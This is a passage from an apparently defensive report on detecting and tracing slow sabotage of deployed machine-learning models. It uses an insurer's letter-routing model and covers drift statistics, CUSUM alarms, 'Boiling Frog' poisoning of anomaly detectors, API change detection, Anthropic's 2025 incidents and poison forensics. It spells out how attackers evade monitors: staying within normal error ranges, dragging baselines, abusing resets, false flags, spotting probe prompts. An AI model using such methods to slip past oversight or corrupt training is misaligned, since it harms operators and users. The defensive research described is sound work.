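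Even a developer with full access to its own model can miss a decline. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that worsened answers from its model Claude in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one version. They were accidental, but they suggest that careful sabotage might also go undetected for weeks.

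### What an owner can watch, and how late each sign arrives

The insurer receives about 270 letters a day. The delays below are rough guesses for a company of that kind.

| Sign | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: length, language, source of the letters | Same day | Doesn't measure whether the answers are right |
| Outputs: share of letters sent to each department, the model's confidence | Same day | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
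| Accuracy on a random sample that a clerk labels | One or two days | Costs labour every day |
| Accuracy judged by which department finally dealt with the letter | Weeks | Late, and missing for open cases |
| User ratings and corrections | Days | Few users give them, and attackers can too |
| Overrides, where a clerk changes the model's decision | Same day to a few days | Only covers errors that somebody noticed |
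| Complaints | Weeks | Many people never complain |
| Hours that staff spend on correction | A month | Late, and affected by staffing |

Overrides, complaints and hours deserve more attention than engineers usually give them, because an attacker who wants to erode confidence is trying to change these figures. They can also change a lot while accuracy stays almost the same. Suppose the model misroutes 5 per cent of letters and each mistake takes up three minutes of a clerk's time, or about 40 minutes a day for all the clerks together. If errors rise to 6 per cent, the clerks lose another eight minutes a day, too little to notice on a timesheet. But if they stop trusting the model and spend thirty seconds reading every letter, they lose more than two hours a day.

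The insurer can learn more by comparing the clerks' overrides with the labelled sample. If clerks change 9 per cent of the model's decisions when only 5 per cent are wrong, at least four in every nine overrides replace a right answer, so their trust in the model has fallen further than its accuracy. It is at least as worrying if 6 per cent of decisions are wrong and clerks change only 2 per cent, because they have probably stopped checking, and any letter they approve without checking may enter the next round of training with a false label.

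User ratings are the least reliable of these signs, because an attacker with enough accounts can lower them without touching the model, or raise them to hide a real decline. They are still worth recording, but the insurer should confirm a change in ratings on its own sample before acting on it. That sample has to be random, because one drawn from letters that clerks have queried would show how often the clerks are right, but very little about the letters nobody queried.

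### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of items has moved between two periods. The owner divides the items into categories. If *p* is a category's share of the baseline and *q* is its share now, then

PSI = (q₁ − p₁) × ln(q₁/p₁) + (q₂ − p₂) × ln(q₂/p₂) + …

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the share has stayed the same and positive if it has risen or fallen, so a rise in one category can't hide a fall in another.

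Suppose 40 per cent of the insurer's letters used to arrive by web form, 30 per cent by email, 20 per cent by post and 10 per cent through brokers. This month the shares are 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent. Email and post contribute nothing, and the other two give

PSI = −0.05 × ln(0.875) + 0.05 × ln(1.5) = 0.007 + 0.020 = 0.027

A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. By that rule the insurer would ignore the result, but the thresholds don't depend on the number of letters. With four categories, a baseline of 100,000 letters and 8,300 letters this month, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 3 × (1/8,300 + 1/100,000), or 0.0004. The mix has certainly changed, whether because brokers are selling more policies or because somebody is sending letters in their name.

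The insurer can apply the same formula to the model's outputs, but it is a poor way to detect a small loss of accuracy. Suppose 40 per cent of letters normally go to claims and 30 per cent to billing, and the error rate rises by one percentage point because the model starts sending some claims letters to billing. The shares become 39 and 31 per cent, which adds only 0.0006 to the index, hardly more than chance adds in a month. If the model also sends the same number of billing letters to claims, the index doesn't change. An owner who wants to measure accuracy has to pay somebody to label a sample.

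### Adding up small daily differences

Take a larger company whose staff check 1,000 of a model's answers every day, chosen at random. The share of wrong answers has been 5 per cent, and one morning it rises to 6 per cent and stays there. Chance makes the daily figure vary around 5 per cent with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

The simplest alarm sounds when a day's figure is more than three standard deviations above normal, here 7.07 per cent. If the true error rate is 6 per cent, that happens on about one day in twelve or thirteen, so the company waits about 13 days on average for an alarm.

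It can halve the wait, roughly, with a cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of the excess errors:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5 − 0.5)

Here xₜ is the percentage of wrong answers on day *t*, 5 is the baseline, and 0.5 is an allowance, set at half the rise the company wants to catch. While the error rate stays near the baseline, the allowance keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a one-point rise, the total climbs by about half a point a day. The alarm sounds when the total passes 3.45 points, or five standard deviations.

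| Day | Wrong answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6.8% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 2.7 |
| 7 | 5.9% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 6.5% | 4.1, alarm |

None of these days would have set off the simple alarm. The cumulative sum detects the rise in seven or eight days on average. It also gives less than one false alarm every ten years, while the simple alarm gives one every year or two.

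An attacker who does less damage goes undetected for longer. With the same settings, a rise of 0.4 points takes about ten weeks to detect, and a rise of 0.2 points takes more than a year. The company could lower the allowance to catch smaller rises, but it would then have to raise the threshold to avoid more false alarms, which would delay the detection of large rises. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case, set in 2028, in which foreign agents corrupt a coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs, but keep the rate within the normal range for AI-written software. The developer finds out only nine months after the first victims started using the model.

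Sample size limits the insurer much more than the choice of test. The insurer receives fewer than 1,000 letters a day, and labelling that many would take more than eight hours. If a clerk labels 100 a day, which takes 50 minutes, a cumulative sum needs about five weeks to detect a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, even if the insurer accepts a false alarm every two or three years. The insurer might reasonably decide a five-week delay is acceptable for misrouted letters and label more of the suspected fraud cases, where each mistake costs more.

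### A baseline that follows the decline

All of this assumes that the 5 per cent stays fixed. Many monitoring systems instead compare each period with the one before, to avoid updating the baseline by hand. Suppose an attacker lowers a model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points a week, and the alarm sounds at a fall of one point. Ignoring chance variation, the figures look like this.

| Week | Accuracy | Fall since the previous week | Fall since the start |
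|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 94.6% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 94.2% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 0.4 | 1.2, alarm |
| 52 | 74.2% | 0.4 | 20.8 |

The week-to-week comparison never triggers an alert, even after the model has lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. Comparing the model with a fixed baseline detects the attack in week three.

Acceptance testing has the same weakness if the insurer compares each new model only with the one it will replace, so the original trusted model is worth keeping long after it leaves service.

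A baseline that a program learns from recent data is weaker still, because the attacker can supply some of that data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied this in a detector that watches a large computer network for denial-of-service attacks. Every week, the detector learned the main patterns in that week's traffic, and it raised an alarm when too much of the new traffic didn't fit them. An attacker who planned to flood one route could first send extra traffic along it in varying amounts, so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal.

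Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic on one link increased this to 28 per cent with a single week of poisoning that raised average traffic by 10 per cent. To make the detector miss half the floods, an attacker with one week had to raise traffic by about 18 per cent, which an operator might well notice.

The gradual version of the attack needed much less added traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues named it "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water warming. When the added traffic raised the volume by 5 per cent a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15 per cent a week it missed more than 70 per cent. The detector discarded whatever it flagged before retraining, but on the slower schedules it flagged only about 5 per cent of the poison. Filtering a detector's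 training data with the detector itself gives little protection once the poison has begun to shift what the detector treats as normal.

Their defence, ANTIDOTE, learns the patterns using medians, which extreme values can't easily distort. The ordinary detector looks for the directions in which traffic varies most and measures variation by squared distances from the average, so a few very large values have a large effect. For example, the numbers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have an average and a median of 5. If an attacker changes the 7 to 102, the average rises to 24 but the median stays at 5. Attackers must control at least half of the data to move a median as far as they like.

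With the same amount of poison, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector, and without poison it did almost as well as the original. When traffic rose by 2 per cent a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50 per cent. Faster poisoning eventually failed because ANTIDOTE rejected more of it as the volumes grew. Very slow poisoning still made gradual progress, so using medians delayed the attack but didn't stop it.

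These multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. The researchers had six months of real traffic, but it varied so much that the original detector often performed badly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The defender therefore has an easier task in this experiment than in practice. The variation in real traffic is also why operators retrain their detectors.

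### How far an attacker can drag a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out limits on this kind of attack for a simpler detector. The detector represents each item as a point and takes the average of *n* normal points as its centre. It accepts a new point only if it lies within a fixed radius of the centre, and each accepted point shifts the centre slightly. The attacker keeps supplying points just inside the boundary, all on the same side, until the centre has moved far enough for the detector to accept something harmful.

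The speed depends on the detector's memory. If it remembers everything, the first bad point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each one is averaged with more points than the last. After *i* bad points, the centre has moved by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If the detector remembers only a fixed number of points, *n*, and drops an old one whenever it accepts a new one, every bad point moves the centre by the same 1/n, and the total is

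i/n

The table shows what this means for a detector with 1,000 points.

| Distance to move the centre | Bad points needed, unlimited memory | Bad points needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector that keeps all its past data is much harder for an attacker to shift a long way, but it adapts just as slowly to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov consider this design impractical for that reason.

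Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Normally honest points keep arriving too, and they pull the centre back. If the attacker controls a share ν of the new points, the two forces balance when the centre has moved by

ν / (1 − ν)

radii on average, and more time doesn't help. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20 per cent by 0.25.

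Kloft and Laskov tested this on ten days of real web requests and 20 known attacks on web servers. The attacker needed to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the target. The formula was accurate. For the hardest target, the theoretical threshold was 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16. One attacker would rarely supply that much of a busy website's traffic, but could easily do so on a rarely used feedback form, where five ratings out of thirty are already 17 per cent.

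The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest points. If the centre moves so far that honest points fall outside the boundary, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. The detector first collects new data, for example over 24 hours, and measures how much honest data it would now reject. If the false alarm rate is above 0.5 per cent, a threshold that was reasonable in their tests, the detector stops learning and the owner restores a safe earlier version.

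The result also assumes that honest data stays centred on the same place. When real-world conditions change, honest points also move the centre, and the formula no longer shows how much of the movement an attacker caused.

Later research has turned to neural networks that keep learning in use, for which nobody has such simple formulas. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) explains why gradual attacks are harder to plan against such detectors in industrial control systems. The attacker affects the detector only indirectly, through changes to its weights during training, and has to anticipate the effects of each poisoned signal far ahead. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attackers can target the drift detectors that choose data for retraining malware detectors, though adding more poison sometimes made the attack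 less successful. These difficulties hinder attackers but don't guarantee that a detector is safe.

### Fixed baselines and honest change

A fixed baseline is the best protection against slow poisoning, but it also sets off the alarm at every lasting change in the world. If the insurer starts to sell a more complicated policy and accuracy permanently drops by 1.5 points, the alarm never stops, and within a few months the staff will ignore it.

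A rolling average is a compromise, and its drawback is easy to calculate. If accuracy falls by *g* points every week, the current figure is always *g* × (*N* + 1)/2 points below the average of the previous *N* weeks. The table applies this formula to an alarm that sounds when the gap reaches one point, again ignoring random variation.

| Baseline | Largest steady loss that never sounds the alarm | Loss after a year at that speed | Alarm after an honest, lasting fall of 1.5 points |
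|---|---|---|---|
| Previous week | 1 point a week | 52 points | 1 week |
| Average of the previous 8 weeks | 0.22 points a week | 11.6 points | 3 weeks |
| Average of the previous 52 weeks | 0.038 points a week | 2 points | 18 weeks |
| Fixed | None | 1 point at most | Until somebody resets it |

Comparing the model with its average over a year limits the attacker to a decline of about two points a year, which is probably tolerable for sorting mail. To guard against a more patient attacker, the insurer also needs a fixed baseline and rules about who may change it.

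1. Keep the first baseline permanently, with its hash, and show the current figures against it on every chart.
2. Use the 52-week average for everyday alarms.
3. Hold each week's data back until somebody has checked the week's alarms, and leave out any week with an unexplained one.
4. Let only a named person reset the fixed baseline, after finding a reason, and record the old figure, the new figure and the reason in the signed log.
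5. Add up the resets. Once they total two points, review the whole system, however convincing each reason was at the time.

The fifth rule exists because an attacker can also exploit resets. Signing off on a small decline every quarter, each time with a plausible market explanation, has the same effect as using a moving baseline.

The insurer can avoid many resets by scoring new kinds of work separately. Letters about the new policy get their own slice and baseline, and the old baseline still applies to the old kinds of letter. The insurer can also rerun the model each month on a frozen set of old letters. Changes in the mail can't affect that score, so a fall would mean the model or the software around it has changed.

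### Customers who see only an interface

Many companies rent a model through a provider's interface (API). They can't check the hash of its weights, and the provider may change the model without telling them, for instance to make it safer or cheaper to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) also describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with altered standing instructions. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Altering the instructions doesn't change the weights, so even a customer who could check the hash would not have detected the change.

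In the statistical test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the customer collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the interface and a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an audit using this method found that a third of the interfaces it checked for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. The test counts any difference as a deviation, so those interfaces were not necessarily worse.

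The method has trouble detecting subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it rarely detected compressed versions of smaller models, and that it did no better than chance when a provider substituted another model for only 20 per cent of requests. The method could also report a difference between two genuine copies of a model that ran on different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is better at detecting partial substitution, but it is designed for openly available models, which customers can run themselves.

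Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, but they can compare the interface with its own past. The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues does this very cheaply. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some interfaces report the logarithms of the highest ones. The customer proceeds as follows:

1. Send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and save the reported log probabilities.
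2. Repeat this ten times, because the figures vary slightly between identical requests, and average them for each token.
3. Do the same later, and calculate the average difference between the two sets:

   S = (1/m) × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|)

   where *a* and *b* are a token's earlier and later averages and *m* is the number of tokens.
4. Shuffle the twenty replies into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least *S*. If they rarely do, the model or something around it has changed.

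This was tested on five open models and 290 slightly altered versions of them. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
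| Model equality testing, 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The cheap method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but all three had difficulty detecting a common form of light fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the scores may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 interfaces from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per interface per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. A customer can therefore expect a change every few months to a year or so, and an attacker will rarely be the cause.

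The main obstacle is that few interfaces report log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 23 per cent of the reachable ones did. The team's 2026 method, B3IT, needs nothing except the answers. It relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The chance that the model picks token A over token B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where *d* is A's lead in the model's internal scores and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness the model uses. If a small change to the weights moves *d* from 0 to 0.02, the chance at a temperature of 1 goes from 50 to 50.5 per cent, which would take tens of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it goes from 50 to 88 per cent, and a few dozen are enough.

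To find such prompts, the customer sends many random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that don't always get the same answer. For most of the interfaces tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Chauvin and colleagues report that B3IT detects changes about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only the answers. They tried it on 131 interfaces. *One Token Is Enough* uses a related idea to identify which model is answering. When asked for a random number or the result of a coin toss, each language model gives some answers more often than others, in its own pattern, so a collection of one-word answers works as a fingerprint.

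Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A customer who runs a test every hour runs 8,760 a year, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, 438 of them would give a false alarm if the model never changed. Getting about one false alarm a year requires a threshold near one in 9,000. The customer should also compare new replies with both the first set and last week's, because a model that changes in small steps could otherwise go unnoticed, as in the moving baseline example. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise a lone "x" that arrives every hour and send it to the original model.

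These methods detect changes to the model and its surroundings, most of which are harmless or even improvements. They also can't detect adversarial inputs sent to an unchanged model. But they cost only a few cents a year, and a customer can use them to decide when to pay for a real test. If the insurer rented its model, it could run the hourly check and keep a private set of labelled letters ready. When the check raised an alarm, the insurer could run those letters through the interface and compare each answer with the one it saved on the day it signed the contract.

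## Telling an attack from an accident, tracing its source and repairing the damage

When a monitoring alarm goes off, the owner knows that accuracy has fallen but not why. Most declines have innocent causes, so an owner who treats every one as sabotage will waste labour and may wrongly accuse a clerk or supplier. Mistaking sabotage for an accident can leave a saboteur at work for weeks, as may have happened at ByteDance.

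### Five possible causes

| Cause | When the decline begins | Where it shows | What favours this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Any day, often after an event outside the company | New or growing kinds of input | The model does as well as before on old inputs |
| Software fault | Soon after an update or a change of settings | One server, version or file format | The same weights do well on the old software |
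| Poor labels | When a retrained model enters service | Inputs that people find hard, or one labeller's work | The labeller repeats the mistakes when labelling the items again |
| Machine-generated training text | At one retraining after another | Rare subjects in general, and less varied answers | The share of machine-written text has grown |
| Hostile action | Any of these times | Often one source, account or subject | Unlogged changes, broken hashes, accounts acting together, somebody who gains |

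The insurer can rule out several of these in a day or two by changing one thing at a time.

1. Copy the logs, data, settings and weights before anybody repairs anything.
2. Hash the weights in service and compare the result with the approved hash.
3. Run the frozen set of old letters through the current system. If the score is as good as before, the mail has probably changed, or somebody is sending adversarial inputs.
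4. If the score has fallen, run the same weights on a saved copy of the old software. A recovery points to a software fault.
5. If that doesn't help, run the previous weights on the current software. A recovery points to the last retraining, and so to its data, labels or code.
6. List every change that anyone made shortly before the decline, and sort the errors by source, account and kind of letter.

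None of the signs of hostile action is conclusive. A hash can fail to match because an engineer ran a legitimate script and forgot to log it. False labels from a single account may come from a labeller who misunderstood the instructions. To test this, the insurer could mix 50 of the disputed letters into that labeller's next batch. A confused person will probably make the same mistakes again, although a careful saboteur might too.

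It is also easy to find somebody who gains from a decline. A beneficiary is stronger evidence of an attack when the errors help one party in a specific way, for instance by sending one law firm's claims to a department that pays without review. It is weaker evidence for erosion, where the attacker gains from lost confidence and any error serves that purpose.

### Why the speed of a decline is a poor guide

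NSA's rule of thumb for owners is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to be poisoning, because intruders often want large effects quickly.

That may be true of intruders in general, but an attacker who wants to erode confidence over time has good reason to go slowly. The rule would have classified the "Boiling Frog" attack on network detectors as drift. It would also mistake many accidents for attacks, because many accidents are abrupt. One of NSA's examples of a cause of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would make every distance about 1.6 times as large at once.

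Comparing the start of the decline with the dates of updates and retraining is more useful. Poisoned data takes effect only through retraining, so it tends to cause a sudden drop on the day the new model enters service, however slowly the attacker planted it. If accuracy starts to fall between two retrainings, poisoned training data is a less likely cause than changed conditions, a software fault, adversarial inputs or a swapped file. This clue is weaker if the owner retrains every night, because many small drops look like a gradual decline.

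### Six weeks of faults at Anthropic

A model's answers can get worse without an attacker, as Claude's did in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
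| A wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices | 4 and 12 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff still didn't connect them with the change. On 12 September Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It closed the case on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault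 began.

Anthropic says its tests missed the problem partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also wasn't running quality tests continuously on its production systems, where the routing fault was. Its privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bad answers harder to find and reproduce.

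The fault would have been hard to detect in an average score anyway. Even if every misrouted answer in early August had been wrong, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. By the formula used for acceptance tests, reliably detecting such a fall in a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would take about 23,000 questions before the fault and the same number after it. But some users had far more trouble than the average suggests, because once the system sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-ups there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Their persistent and specific reports led to the investigation.

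The evidence for an accident was that each fault began with a change Anthropic had made itself and affected particular servers or models, with no pattern in what users were asking about. An outsider could easily have suspected an attack, because the decline worsened abruptly, affected only some users, and put foreign words into English sentences. Anthropic had an interest in finding an innocent explanation, but its account is detailed enough to be convincing. The weakest part concerns the compiler bug's effect on Sonnet 4, which engineers could not reproduce. They reversed the change there as a precaution.

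A second decline followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three product changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

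The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the company's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one that ran only inside the company and one that hid the bug in most sessions, also made it hard to reproduce. An investigator should therefore test the exact version that users have, because the developers' own copy may not have the fault. Engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the model's standing instructions one at a time and measuring the effect of each. One of the evaluations they had added showed a 3 per cent drop.

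### When models learn from machine-written text

Model collapse is the decline of a generative model when developers train each new version on text or images that earlier versions produced. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round *t* as a mixture:

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) × D₀ + λₜ × Pₜ

Here D₀ is the human data, Pₜ is the current model's output, and λₜ is the share of machine-made material. Common patterns become more common with each round, and rare ones gradually disappear.

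For example, suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts deals with a rare subject, and the next model trains on only 1,000 of those texts. The chance that none of them covers the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model can't learn the subject, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

Xie and Hu say model collapse is generally irreversible and warn that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. But they also cite studies in which models stayed stable because developers kept enough real data in every round, so the danger depends on the task and the mix of real and synthetic data. If a model does collapse, an owner who has kept the original human data can train a new one.

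Model collapse has measurable signs. The most common words become more probable, the model's text contains fewer distinct sequences of words, and performance on rare subjects falls early. Narrow poisoning can also damage performance on a rare subject, so the owner should check whether only one rare subject has declined or many unrelated ones have declined together, which suggests collapse. Deliberately flooding the training data with machine-written text would produce the same signs, and the owner could identify that attack only by tracing where the text came from.

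Only the insurer's chatbot is at risk of collapse in this sense, because the other models classify letters and don't write them. But the mail-routing model can get into a similar loop when clerks approve its decisions without checking them.

### Working out the odds of an attack

An investigator can combine findings by updating the odds of an attack. If one alarm in 100 comes from an attack, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The investigator then multiplies the odds by each finding's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that finding appears after an attack than after an ordinary decline.

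The insurer compares its training file with the trusted copy and finds 600 altered labels that no log entry explains. Say this happens in 60 per cent of attacks and 3 per cent of ordinary declines, a ratio of 20. It then notices that nearly all the altered labels send complaints to the sales department, where they will miss the legal deadline for a reply. Say a pattern this harmful appears in 40 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of ordinary declines, a ratio of 10. If the two findings are independent,

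odds = (1/99) × 20 × 10 = 200/99, or about 2 to 1

On the same figures, out of 10,000 alarms, 100 would be attacks and 9,900 would be ordinary declines. Both findings would turn up in 24 of the attacks and about 12 of the ordinary declines.

Odds of 2 to 1 that there was an attack are a chance of about 67 per cent. That is enough to preserve the evidence, restrict access to the file and start a proper investigation, but not to accuse anyone. An owner who made an accusation every time the odds reached this level would be wrong in one case out of three. The 67 per cent is also only the chance that there was an attack. If five people could have edited the file and nothing yet distinguishes them, the chance that any particular one of them did it is about 13 per cent.

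All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. There is no recorded case of an attack that slowly worsened a deployed model, so a starting probability of one in 100 may be far too high. If the starting odds are 1 to 999, the same findings raise them to only 1 to 5.

Whether the findings are independent matters as much as the starting odds. An engineer who reorganised the complaints categories with a script and forgot to log it would have caused both findings. If that possibility makes the second finding, given the first, only twice as likely with an attack as without one, the odds of an attack fall to 40 to 99, a 29 per cent chance. The insurer should therefore look for a single innocent explanation for all the findings before it multiplies their likelihood ratios.

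Evidence against an attack changes the odds in the same way. If the insurer learned that a software update was installed on the day the decline began, and this was five times as likely without an attack, the 2 to 1 odds of an attack would fall to about 2 to 5. If it instead found a login record that was 50 times as likely under attack, the odds would rise to about 100 to 1, though the login might belong to someone whose password the attacker had stolen.

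### Tracing wrong answers to their data

If the last retraining caused the decline, the insurer next has to find the training examples responsible. The easiest way is to follow the provenance records. The insurer collects the letters that the model now misroutes, searches the training data for similar ones with false labels, and looks up the batch, labeller and date of each. If the false labels were spread evenly, each of the contractor's 40 batches would supply about 2.5 per cent of them. If one batch supplies 60 per cent, the insurer can narrow its search to the 2,500 letters in that batch.

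When the records are missing or don't narrow the search, the owner can try to measure each example's influence, meaning how far it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly but takes far too long. Most methods estimate it from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Let *g* be the gradient for the wrong answer and *h* the gradient for a training example. A small training step of size η on that example changes the loss on the wrong answer by about

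−η × (g · h)

In a model with two weights, let *g* be (3, 1). A training example with *h* = (2, 1) gives g · h = 7, so training on it lowered the loss on the wrong answer and made that answer more likely. One with *h* = (−1, 2) gives −1, so it made the wrong answer slightly less likely. The classical influence function also corrects for the curvature of the loss, using a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. No one can compute this correction exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

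The approximations have performed poorly on large models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models on data that included a small set of planted bad examples. They then had each method rank the training examples by their influence on the resulting bad answers. The figures below are for the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2.

| Method | Harmful examples among the 100 ranked highest | Backdoor examples among the 100 ranked highest |
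|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% |

RepT ranks training examples by how similar they are to the case being traced in two respects: the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the direction in which that representation would have to change to produce the start of the answer. It can also identify the words within an example that mattered most. The results reported by its developers are impressive, but all the planted examples in each test taught the model the same behaviour, which probably made them resemble one another. A careless labeller's scattered mistakes would be harder to find this way.

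### Searching for groups of bad examples

A single poisoned example usually has little effect, so *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) searches for groups of them. Its method, the first designed to trace a wrong answer back to the poisoned data that caused it, starts from one input that the model got wrong.

1. Estimate how each training example affects the model's weights, and divide the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
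2. Make the model approximately forget one cluster by further training.
3. Check the model's confidence in the wrong answer. If it is at least as high as before, the forgotten cluster was innocent, so set it aside.
4. Divide what is left and repeat until no more innocent examples come out.

Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4 per cent of the examples it identified as poisoned were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8 per cent of all the poisoned examples (its recall). A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. When they tried an influence function on one of the simpler attacks, precision and recall were both below 69 per cent, and on a larger dataset the calculation had not finished after 15 days. Attackers could disguise their data, but this weakened the attack more than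 the tracing. In one test, disguise cut the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent, while the tracing was still about 96 per cent precise.

The method can also help distinguish poisoning from other errors. If the model loses confidence in the wrong answer whichever cluster it forgets, the error probably doesn't depend on one group of bad data. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary mistakes, and it attributed none of them to poisoning. But an honest labeller who consistently mislabels one kind of letter produces a group of examples with the same effect as poison. The method would find those letters but couldn't show whether the labeller meant harm.

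All six attacks were targeted, so the results are little evidence of how well the method handles a general decline, in which the wrong answers may have many unrelated causes. Training with and without each batch remains the more direct test for a general decline. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that the method did worse when the training data was unbalanced, as the insurer's is. Their own work is on federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data. The server saves copies of the model and of each participant's contributions during training so that it can later identify who supplied the poison.

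Newer methods use language models for the search. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace insecure suggestions from programming assistants. A language model first describes the flaw in a reported suggestion. A search program then finds the training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each one contains the same flaw. The method needs no gradients, which developers rarely keep. In most tests, attackers had planted 20 bad files among 80,000 clean ones, and Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false identifications.

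With so few bad files, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would mean blaming 80 clean ones. The method also finds code that resembles the bad output, which is weaker evidence than showing that the code caused it, so a programmer who made the same mistake innocently would look just as guilty. Gao and colleagues also assume that users report bad suggestions honestly.

An attacker may break that assumption on purpose. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts an error so that it is traced to an innocent data supplier. They recommend assigning blame only when there are reliable provenance records and a person has confirmed the result. A false flag would suit an attacker whose goal is erosion, because the owner might drop a good supplier and spend months replacing its data.

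### Removing poison without retraining

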